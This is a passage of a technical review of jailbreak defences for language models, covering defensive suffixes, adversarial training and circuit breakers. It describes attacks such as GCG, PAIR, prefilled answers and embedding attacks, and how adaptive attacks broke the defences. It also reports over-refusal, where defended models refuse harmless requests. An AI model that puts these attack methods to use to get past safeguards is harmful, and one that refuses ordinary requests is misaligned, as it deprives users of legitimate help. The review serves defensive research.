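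Finding a suffix takes much less computation than retraining a model. Zhou and colleagues found one in a few hours on a single graphics processor, and a defender can add the same suffix to the input of any other model that reads text, including commercial models with secret weights.

### The search for a suffix

The search starts from 25 harmful requests, picked at random from AdvBench, a list that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. The target is Llama-2-7B. Three attacks stand in for the full attack set: GCG, PAIR and a popular hand-written role-play template. It then runs as follows:

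1. Append the current suffix to each request and attack the result. GCG and PAIR produce new jailbreaks against the suffix, and GCG stops when it succeeds or reaches a fixed compute budget. The role-play template stays the same.
2. For each request, keep the jailbreak with the lowest adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$, which is the one that makes the harmful target most likely.
3. For each of the 20 positions in the suffix, use the gradient of the safe loss $L_{\text{safe}}$, added up over the 25 jailbreaks, to list the 256 replacement tokens that look most likely to lower it.
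4. Pick 64 of these swaps at random, compute the exact safe loss after each, and adopt the swap with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has made 500 swaps, returning to steps 1 and 2 after every 50.

The first two steps approximate the attacker's inner problem, and the next two approximate the defender's outer problem. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 640,000 possible single swaps. The search uses the gradient to shortlist 5,120 of them, then tests 64 of those, or about 1%, at each step. GCG tests 512 per step, which matches the estimate by Zhou and colleagues that a defensive suffix takes about an eighth as much computation to find as an attacking one.

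Robust Prompt Optimization only roughly approximates the inner problem, for two reasons. The attacker gets only ten turns during the search. Between turns, the defender makes 50 swaps in a 20-token suffix, enough to replace every token twice, so for much of the search the defender is improving the suffix against jailbreaks made for an earlier version.

Selecting by $L_{\text{adv}}$ probably also favours GCG, because it is the only one of the three attacks that minimises this loss directly. A role-play prompt may get a harmful answer that opens in the character's voice, and the loss would then be high even though the jailbreak worked.

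The choice of target model also matters, because Llama-2-7B already resisted these attacks fairly well. On JailbreakBench, without any defence, PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests, GCG on 2% and the template on none, although GCG reached 32% on HarmBench. Many of the jailbreaks in the search therefore probably failed even without the suffix, and the suffix only made a likely refusal more likely. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RPO strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse and does not add a new one. If so, it should help little on models with weak safety training.

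### What the propositions establish

Zhou and colleagues also present four theoretical results. To state them simply, suppose each output has a score from 0 (harmful) to 1 (harmless). For a given request, let $u_\tau$ be the lowest score an attacker $\tau$ can force from the undefended model, and $d_\tau$ the lowest score the same attacker can force from the defended model. The benefit of the defence is the average of $d_\tau-u_\tau$ over the requests. The published definition uses a sum, but the proofs require an average.

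The paper does not prove its first proposition, that this benefit is never negative for the requests and the attacker used in the search. The proposition depends on the search finding the best suffix, but step 4 adopts the best of the 64 swaps even when all are worse than the current suffix.

Next comes a lemma about new requests drawn from the same source, with the same attacker. If $n$ is the number of requests in the search, the lemma states that

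$$P(\text{benefit in the search}-\text{benefit on new requests}\ge\epsilon)\le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

The proof relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which here requires that replacing one request change the average by at most $1/n$. This holds if the suffix is chosen before the requests are drawn. But the lemma is flawed because it evaluates the suffix on the same 25 requests RPO used to fit it. Replacing one of them could lead the search to a different suffix and change all 25 scores.

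Making the lemma hold for every possible suffix at once would repair it, but this multiplies the right-hand side by the number of suffixes, about $10^{90}$. A developer would then need about 10,500 requests to be 95% confident that the benefit on new requests is at most 10 percentage points smaller than on those requests. This bound is pessimistic, but 25 requests are too few even for a suffix fixed in advance, since the benefit could still be up to 24 points smaller. A simpler remedy is to measure the benefit on requests that the search did not use, as Zhou and colleagues do in their experiments.

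The third result concerns an unknown attacker $\zeta$, and its definition contains a mistake. The benefit against $\zeta$ should be the average of $d_\zeta-u_\zeta$, with both models facing the new attacker. The published formula uses $d_\tau-u_\zeta$, so the undefended model faces the new attacker while the defended model still faces the old one. The proof then splits this quantity into two parts:

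$$\text{average}(d_\tau-u_\zeta)=\text{average}(d_\tau-u_\tau)+\text{average}(u_\tau-u_\zeta)$$

A stronger attacker lowers $u_\zeta$ and so *raises* the total, which is why the guarantee in the final theorem grows when it should shrink.

On HarmBench, RPO lowered PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 50.3% to 32.5%, a benefit of 17.8 points. If PAIR is the known attacker, we can compare the formula with results from two attacks that the search did not use. AutoDAN evolves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and in the few-shot attack a model writes new prompts based on earlier successful ones.

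| New attack on Vicuna | ASR without RPO | ASR with RPO | Measured benefit | Benefit by the published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, stronger than PAIR | 65.9% | 59.5% | 6.4 points | 33.4 points |
| Few-shot, weaker than PAIR | 32.2% | 13.0% | 19.2 points | −0.3 points |

The few-shot attack also contradicts the proposition itself, which implies a benefit of at least 17.8 points by this formula. The last step of the proof is wrong because it replaces the average of $u_\tau-u_\zeta$ with the share of requests on which the new attacker is stronger. The average is negative when the new attacker is weaker, but a share can't be negative.

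A correct version needs a third term:

$$\text{average}(d_\zeta-u_\zeta)=\text{average}(d_\tau-u_\tau)+\text{average}(u_\tau-u_\zeta)-\text{average}(d_\tau-d_\zeta)$$

The new term measures how much more damage the new attacker does to the defended model than the old one did. Nobody can know this without running the new attack against the defence, so evidence that RPO works against unknown attacks has to come from experiments.

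### Results on JailbreakBench and HarmBench

RPO's results on JailbreakBench were the best published at the time, though the models tested are now old. RPO cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on GPT-4, from 76% to 6% on GPT-3.5 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna. GCG's success rate fell to 0% on all six models tested. The suffix was optimized on Llama-2-7B, so it transferred to other models.

The role-play template was the exception. On Vicuna, the suffix reduced the template's success rate only from 79% to 70%, although the template was one of the three attacks used in the search. Having a model rephrase the prompt reduced the rate to 15%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna has too little safety training to respond to the suffix. Another possible reason is that the search rarely selected the template.

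The true attack success rates were probably higher than these figures, both with and without RPO, because the judge was Llama Guard, which misses many harmful completions. The drop in GCG's success is also weak evidence for RPO in particular, because optimised token strings are fragile. Rephrasing the prompt cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 58% to 4%, and adding a few examples to the prompt cut it to 1%.

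HarmBench was a harder test, and the gains were smaller. Over six attacks, the average success rate fell from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. Two of the six, GCG and PAIR, had been part of the search. The other four were AutoDAN, TAP, the few-shot attack and PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. Separating the two groups shows where the gains came from:

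| Model | GCG | PAIR | Average of the four new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 65.6% → about 18% | 50.3% → 32.5% | 43.0% → 31.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.9% → 6.7% | 9.4% → 5.0% | 4.2% → 2.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.6% → 9.3% | 36.3% → 29.4% | 21.1% → 18.0% |
| GPT-4 | 22.3% → 9.0% | 33.8% → 31.2% | 14.8% → 13.5% |

The new attacks can't fully explain the smaller gains on HarmBench. PAIR was in the search, but its success rate on GPT-4 fell by only 2.6 points on HarmBench, compared with 44 points on JailbreakBench. HarmBench also has a different judge and different requests. Some of these requests concern copyright or refer to a text that the user supplies, and the 25 requests in the search included neither kind. A suffix can therefore fail on new requests as well as on new attacks.

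Comparisons within HarmBench are cleaner because the requests and the judge stay the same. GCG's success rate fell by more than half on every model, and this drop accounts for nearly two thirds of the average gain on GPT-4. Jailbreaks in ordinary language got through the GPT models almost as often as before, whether or not the search had used them. On Vicuna, the suffix lowered the success rate of new attacks by 11 points on average, but they still succeeded 32% of the time. RPO's suffix mostly protects against token strings and helps only slightly against attacks that people can read.

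### When the attacker knows the suffix

For these two benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues used the jailbreak prompts supplied with each benchmark. They also ran an adaptive test, in which GCG and PAIR optimised new jailbreaks with the suffix in place. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%, while on Llama 2 both stayed at 0%. The attacks had their usual budgets of 500 steps for GCG and 30 parallel searches of at most three rounds for PAIR.

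Other researchers could not reproduce this resistance. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the published Llama 2 suffix on 100 AdvBench requests. The suffix lowered the average success rate of attacks prepared without knowledge of it from 51.5% to 16.8%. When the attacks could take the suffix into account, the average was 52.6%, and GCG's success rate was 92%, compared with 0% in the original test.

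The 92% is probably too high, because Xiong and colleagues judged success by phrase matching. In the same tests, GCG succeeded only 55% of the time on Llama 2 without any defence, so RPO's suffix appears to have made the attack easier. This may be because gibberish at the end of the prompt sometimes leads the model to produce text that is neither a refusal nor an answer, which phrase matching counts as a jailbreak. But a gap of 92 points is too large to dismiss, and Nasr and colleagues later reached success rates of 96% and 98% against RPO with stronger attacks.

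### The cost to ordinary users

RPO's objective has no term for harmless requests, so the search does not penalise a suffix that makes the model refuse everything. Zhou and colleagues used two benchmarks to check whether the suffix hurt general performance. On MT-Bench, which rates answers in conversations on a ten-point scale, Vicuna fell from 6.57 to 5.96, GPT-3.5 from 8.32 to 7.81 and GPT-4 from 9.32 to 9.20. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell by at most two points.

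Zhou and colleagues saw no unnecessary refusals, but some replies mentioned the suffix. For instance, when asked why cats rub against people's legs, a model first remarked that there seemed to be a typing error at the end of the message. This happened mostly with short prompts. Since strong jailbreaks tend to be long, Zhou and colleagues propose adding the suffix only to long prompts, but an attacker who knew this rule would look for a short jailbreak.

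General tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the ones an overcautious model is most likely to refuse. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 500 such requests, including one from a student who had "bombed" a test and wanted help with an apology. Vicuna answered 91% of them without a defence and 12% with RPO. Its MMLU score also fell from 54.7% to 26.0%, about the same as random guessing.

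That is far worse than the one-point drop on MMLU that Zhou and colleagues measured on Vicuna. The suffixes probably differed, since the later comparison used a training set of 50 GCG and hand-written jailbreaks. If so, the search can produce a harmless suffix or a very damaging one depending on the data, and its objective does not measure the difference.

### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

A similar method from the same year does include a term for harmless requests. In Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), which Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, the defender adds a prefix of 15 tokens before the user's text. The attacker again minimises $L_{\text{adv}}$, but the defender minimises a weighted sum:

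$$\min_{\text{prefix}}\;\alpha\,\big[-\log p(y_b\mid x_b)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x})$$

Here $x_b$ is an ordinary question with the prefix in front, $y_b$ is a good answer to it, and $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked request. The ordinary questions come from a set of 100 that people typed into Bing. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two aims. When Mo and colleagues lowered it, the model resisted attacks better but became less useful.

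PAT trains against only one attack, a GCG-style string of 20 tokens shared by all 25 harmful requests. Attacker and defender take turns for 100 rounds, so the attack keeps up with the defence much better than in RPO, where it changes only ten times. But PAT's attack set is narrower than RPO's, and Zhou and colleagues warned that training on GCG alone might limit how well the defence transfers to other attacks.

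The first results did not support this. Across five attacks, four of which were not used to develop the defence, the average success rate fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama 2. A prefix optimised on two Vicuna models cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 34% to 2%. The term for harmless requests seems to have worked on the models used in the search, where MT-Bench scores rose slightly. On GPT-4, though, the score fell by 0.55, a larger drop than the 0.12 with RPO.

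In those tests the attacker did not know the prefix. Mo and colleagues argue that protection against an attacker who knows everything is an ideal rather than a practical goal, since a company can keep its prefix secret. They also tested an attacker who knew the prefix, and attack success rates rose to between 18% and 37% on Vicuna and between 9% and 15% on Llama 2. PAIR, for example, went from 1% to 21% on Vicuna. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger attack of this kind, under which three models with PAT refused at most 2% of 50 harmful requests.

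### Later optimised prompts

In the paper where they retested RPO, Xiong and colleagues also proposed Defensive Prompt Patch, which searches for a suffix that people can read. GPT-4 writes several versions of a starting sentence, and a genetic algorithm replaces words with synonyms, recombines the sentences and keeps those with the best scores. The score is a weighted sum of the log-probability of refusals to harmful requests and the log-probability of good answers to ordinary ones. The search doesn't include an attacker, so the method drops the inner problem.

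It still did better than RPO when Xiong and colleagues tested both on Llama 2. Attacks prepared in advance had an average success rate of 3.8% against it and 16.8% against RPO, while adaptive attacks averaged 15.9% and 52.6%. Even a hand-written reminder to be responsible did better than RPO, with rates of 6.3% and 24.1%, although it made the model less helpful. Xiong and colleagues developed a competing method, and they used phrase matching to judge most of the attacks. Still, their results suggest that RPO gained little from including an attacker in its optimization, at least with the limited attacker it used.

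The winning suffix for Llama 2 only asks politely for a thorough answer to the user's question and does not mention safety, so it can't work by telling the model to refuse. Some ordinary text between the jailbreak and the answer is probably enough to weaken the jailbreak. Suffixes also defended better than prefixes found by the same method. Adaptive GCG attacks succeeded 15% of the time on average against suffixes and 57% against prefixes, which may be one reason why PAT's prefix is vulnerable. On Mistral 7B, which has weaker safety training, the method's suffix limited adaptive GCG to a 39% success rate, but PAIR and TAP both succeeded on about 84% of requests.

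An attacker can study any fixed text for as long as necessary. The later *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) instead trains a small language model to optimise incoming prompts and keeps updating it during use. However, its test jailbreaks came from attacks on the undefended model. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) edits the characters of the user's prompt instead of adding text, following a tree of rules that the developer evolves with a genetic algorithm. The rules need no access to the model's internals, so one set can serve several models.

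Obidov and colleagues instead adapt the defence to each request. Their method, Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO), reads the model's internal state at the layer where harmful and harmless prompts differ most. A small neural network turns that state into a single vector, which the system inserts as an extra token for the remaining layers. During training, the small network learns to produce vectors that lead the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones usefully, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

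DDPO was compared with PAT and RPO on five models. In each cell below, the first number is the average success rate over plain harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak, and the second is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Model | No defence | PAT | RPO | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% / 94.5% | 5.7% / 75.8% | 2.6% / 70.6% | 0.8% / 97.8% |
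| Llama 2 7B | 9.6% / 69.4% | 8.7% / 68.4% | 3.5% / 70.0% | 1.4% / 93.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4% / 90.9% | 21.3% / 79.0% | 3.0% / 11.8% | 0.7% / 95.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% / 91.5% | 62.1% / 86.8% | 58.0% / 97.6% | 0.4% / 94.6% |
| OpenChat 7B | 71.2% / 96.5% | 69.3% / 96.2% | 71.4% / 89.2% | 1.0% / 95.6% |

RPO and PAT made almost no difference on DeepSeek and OpenChat, the two models that were easiest to jailbreak. This fits the idea that a fixed suffix can only strengthen refusals that a model already tends to give. Xiong and colleagues found the same on Starling-7B, another weakly trained model, even with a suffix that RPO's inventors had optimised for it. GCG still succeeded on 78% of requests and AutoDAN on 98%. On DeepSeek, plain harmful requests succeeded more often with RPO (34%) than without it (26%).

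DDPO seems to succeed because it adapts to each request. When Obidov and colleagues trained one fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer, the attack success rate was 47% on Vicuna and 79% on OpenChat. In effect, DDPO gives the model a built-in detector of harmful requests. Unlike RPO, it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it to protect a commercial model. The threat model assumes an attacker who can see the weights, but the experiments include no attack optimised against the defended model. That kind of optimisation raised PAIR's success against PAT from 1% to 21%.

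## How can the objective be trained into a model's weights?

Adversarial training trains refusal into the weights $\theta$, so the model needs no protective text in its prompt. For language models, most of the computation goes into searching for the worst prompt, which has to be repeated at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, the A100, to produce one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, generating eight new attacks per step for 500 training steps would take 55 days on one A100, not counting the rest of the training.

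*Baseline Defenses* tried an alternative that takes less compute, training on a set of harmful prompts that stayed fixed as the model changed, but the result was negative. Some later methods train a second language model to write the attacks. The methods below reduce the compute needed to search for attacks, or do without an attacker.

### R2D2's pool of token attacks

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench, reuses attacks across training steps. It keeps a pool of 180 requests, each with a GCG token string. At every training step, it draws eight requests, improves their strings with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updates the weights. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the strings to keep the attacks varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s.

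With $y^\star$ as the harmful target, $y'$ as a fixed refusal and $x$ as the attacked request, the loss is

$$L=-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y^\star\mid x)\big)-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)+L_{\text{useful}}$$

The first term, the "away" loss, makes the harmful target less likely, and the second, the "toward" loss, makes the refusal more likely. $L_{\text{useful}}$ is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. Without it, the model could minimise the other terms by refusing everything.

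Each attack in the set is a request plus a token string, with no other changes. The attacker is also fairly weak, because each string gets only about 110 GCG steps over the whole training, or fewer if it is restarted, while a normal attack uses 500. Training against it still lowered GCG's success rate to 5.9% on a model built from Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B. The gains were smaller against PAIR, TAP and few-shot attacks, which are the least similar to GCG. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that robustness to many attacks may require training on several kinds.

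The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, slightly below the 6.5 of Mistral's own chat model, but these scores don't reflect a larger problem. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found it by chatting with the model, as they report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. The model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the same request was a polite question. It also complied with harmful requests when they were worded politely. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

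Common benchmarks such as MMLU can miss this problem because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the markers that show a model where each turn of a conversation begins. The R2D2 model refuses far more often with the template than without it.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the discrete search by attacking the embeddings. A model first turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and these vectors can change by tiny amounts, just like pixels. The attacker adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request and follows the gradient towards the harmful target:

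$$\delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\log p_\theta\big(y^\star\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

$E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings of the request, and $\varepsilon$ is between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. Ten gradient steps are enough, so one attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 in R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that the full training needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

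Continuous adversarial training (CAT) then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^\star\mid E(x)+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y'\mid E(x)+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{useful}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where the last term again rewards good answers to harmless prompts. The away term differs from R2D2's. When Xhonneux and colleagues tried $-\log(1-p)$, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful. One reason may be that the probability $p$ of a long completion is already tiny, so $-\log(1-p)$ is almost flat and gives the training little to work with. But $\log p$ can fall without limit, so they add cut-offs that nearly switch off each adversarial term once it has gone far enough.

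A variant called CAPO needs no harmless conversations. It compares the trained model with the original one, whose probabilities are $p_0$:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(y'\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^\star\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(y^\star\mid x)}$$

Here $h$ measures how far training has shifted the model's preference towards refusal. Training moves $h$ towards a target of $1/2\beta$ and no further, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The published formula has a stray minus sign in front, which would push $h$ away from this target.

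In tests on 40 HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded on 10% against a CAT-trained Zephyr and 40% against the R2D2 model, but it still succeeded often against CAT-trained versions of Mistral and Phi-3-mini. No attack succeeded against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, though zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

*MixAT* (2025) widens the attack set by training on reworded requests as well as perturbed embeddings. Zhang and Birrell later tested GCG on 40 requests. It succeeded on none of them against a Zephyr model trained with MixAT, and on 22.5% against one they had trained with CAT.

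### Perturbing the activations

An attack can also change the model's activations, the vectors that each layer produces for the next layer to work on. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this kind of attack in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They reason that later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a small change there may stand in for many different prompts. They also cite evidence that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses a harmful ability rather than removing it.

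Write $a$ for the activations. The attacker minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y^\star\mid a+\delta)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y'\mid a+\delta)\big),\qquad\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

and the defender minimises the same expression with $y^\star$ and $y'$ exchanged. The attack changes only the activations of the prompt, at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit. Sheshadri and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ by trying several values. To protect usefulness, they add either the usual loss on harmless conversations or a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities on them. The penalty generally worked better.

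Their full method adds this latent attack to refusal training and an embedding attack. On Llama 3 8B it gave these results:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Pre-filled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (token strings) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
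| GCG with many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training without an attacker produces most of the improvement, lowering the average from 19.6% to 6.0%. Adding the two attacks lowers it to 1.8%, with a loss of 2.6 points on MMLU. Since the Llama 3 tests always combined the attacks, the results do not show how much the latent attack adds. On Gemma, by contrast, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning without attacks made the model no more robust. How much an attacker helps evidently depends on the model and the data.

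On Llama 2, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successful attacks their judge counted were false positives, so the true attack success rates may be even lower. But they found prompts by hand that jailbroke the trained Llama 3.

### Giving hard examples more weight

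All of these methods average the loss over the training examples, so a few requests that remain easy to jailbreak barely affect the result. WARDEN, Zhang and Birrell's information-theoretic method, keeps the embedding attack but lets an opponent replace the equal weights $P_n$ with a distribution $Q$ that puts more weight on the examples with the highest loss. $Q$ must stay within a set Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $P_n$, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

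Searching over all permitted weightings looks expensive, but their main theorem reduces it to a search for a single number $\lambda$. It requires only a finite set of examples, each with a finite loss $L$, and positive $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$:

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n)\le\epsilon}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n)\big\}=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\big[e^{L/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]\Big\}$$

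Here $\epsilon$ limits the distance, and $\kappa$ is a small penalty that keeps the calculation stable. The two sides are exactly equal, so training can use the right-hand side without approximation. Each example effectively gets a weight proportional to $e^{L/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4. The example with loss 4 gets 31% of the weight when $\lambda+\kappa=10$, and 87% when $\lambda+\kappa=1$.

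The next table shows the results when training recomputes $\lambda$ at every step. The ASR is an average over plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

| Model and base method | ASR before → after | Simple harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
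| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6% → 6.5% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

The improvement on Mistral with CAPO is substantial. Zephyr became so cautious that it refused half of the harmless requests. The gains with CAT are small and could be partly chance, because the test used only 40 harmful requests. Moreover, a publicly available CAT-trained Llama 3 scored 1.3%, while the copy that Zhang and Birrell trained scored 6.3%, a larger difference than WARDEN's gain on that model.

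The weighting also needs careful tuning. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 5, the ASR on Mistral with CAPO was 53.6%, worse than with no reweighting.

### Circuit breakers

A different approach needs no attacker during training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues train a model so that it cannot continue a harmful answer once it has begun one. Many different prompts can lead to the same harmful text, and they argue that the activations behind that text are similar whatever the prompt. The defender then has to cover a set of harmful outputs, which is much easier to list than a set of attacks.

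The method needs two sets of text. One contains harmful completions, and the other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues also add refusals to the retain set and delete the user's request from the harmful examples, so that the model learns to break off the harmful text without unlearning how to refuse. With $r_0$ for the original model's activations and $r_\theta$ for those of the model in training, the two losses are

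$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\cos(r_0,r_\theta)\big)\ \text{ on harmful text},\qquad L_{\text{retain}}=\|r_0-r_\theta\|_2\ \text{ on ordinary text}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to their original direction, and keeps all other activations where they were. During training, the weight on rerouting falls and the weight on retaining rises. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, it typically stops partway or produces nonsense.

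Zou and colleagues compared the results with R2D2:

| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| TAP, prepared on another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
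| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Pre-filled answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

R2D2 does better against GCG, the attack it was trained on, and against requests in other languages. Circuit breakers do better everywhere else. Their lead is wide when the attacker writes the start of the answer, as one would expect of a method that acts on harmful text after it has begun. MT-Bench scores fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama 3.

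During development, Zou and colleagues did use prepared HarmBench attacks to choose the training settings. The training set of harmful outputs also needs to be broad. When they trained a model only on completions about cybercrime, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time on cybercrime but 80.1% on misinformation. They limit their claims to harmful content in single-turn conversations.

Detecting harmful activations provides some of the benefit on its own. Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to read Llama 3's activations and stop the answer when it detected harmful ones. Across five kinds of test, the classifier reduced the average ASR from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers at the same rate of false refusals. However, the attackers in these tests did not know about the classifier.

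### The first re-evaluations

The embedding attack's low success rate soon drew suspicion, because attacks like it, which don't limit how much the embeddings can change, nearly always succeed in other fields. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) changed the optimiser, started from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters, and sampled 20 answers per request during the attack.

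| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The original attack therefore failed largely because its search was weak. The last step gives the attacker more tries, which would raise the success rate on almost any model. Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so their result shows that circuit breakers do not stop an attacker with this much access, but not that they are useless.

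Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks unrealistic against commercial models, because users can send only text, and recommend them mainly as a check on surprisingly good results. The attacks are realistic against models with public weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) had already asked whether such models can be protected from embedding attacks, given that robustness to continuous attacks had been an open problem for a decade.

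*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a blog post published days after the release, tested text attacks on circuit breakers. The original evaluation had mostly used attacks that force the answer to open by agreeing. The post's testers found that an opening that went straight into the content could get through, though they showed this on only one request, after trying several openings. An attack guided by the model's activations broke the defence easily, even when the prompt had to read as fluent text. Nasr and colleagues later broke circuit breakers, among other defences, with adaptive attacks.

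### The dispute over false refusals

The post also reported that circuit breakers raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Zou and colleagues had measured a much smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In later discussion, one reader asked why the two collections gave different results and which matters more. A retest on 200 WildChat prompts roughly confirmed the original figures, with refusals rising from 5.5% to 9%. The rise looks modest beside the 20% refused by Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, though many of that model's refusals concerned copyright or were really requests for clarification. On OR-Bench, Claude 3 Opus refused 9% and GPT-4o 1.5%, and the model with circuit breakers refused noticeably more than either.

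Another reader saw nothing wrong with refusing a prompt that mentions illegal activity, even when the prompt mentions it only to rule it out. But some of the refusals are hard to defend this way. For example, the model refused to help a user who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted to get treatment "without breaking the law".

Both sets of figures are probably right. WildChat shows that most users would rarely notice the change, and OR-Bench shows how it affects the minority whose questions touch on crime, drugs or weapons. False refusals also matter for the robustness results, because a model can resist more attacks just by refusing more of everything. A fair comparison would test methods at the same rate of false refusals on prompts like those in OR-Bench, and the advantage of circuit breakers would probably shrink.

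### Does robustness in embedding space carry over to real prompts?

It does if the attacks in embedding space include all the attacks in text. Every prompt is also a sequence of embeddings. Let $\mathcal{B}(g)$ be the set of embedding sequences that the attacker may use for a request $g$. If it contains $E(x)$ for every prompt $x$ in the attack set $\mathcal{A}(g)$, then

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{A}(g)}H_\theta(x,g)\;\le\;\sup_{e\in\mathcal{B}(g)}H_\theta(e,g)$$

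where $H_\theta(e,g)$ is the chance of a harmful completion when the model starts from the embeddings $e$. Any limit on harm in embedding space would then hold for real prompts as well.

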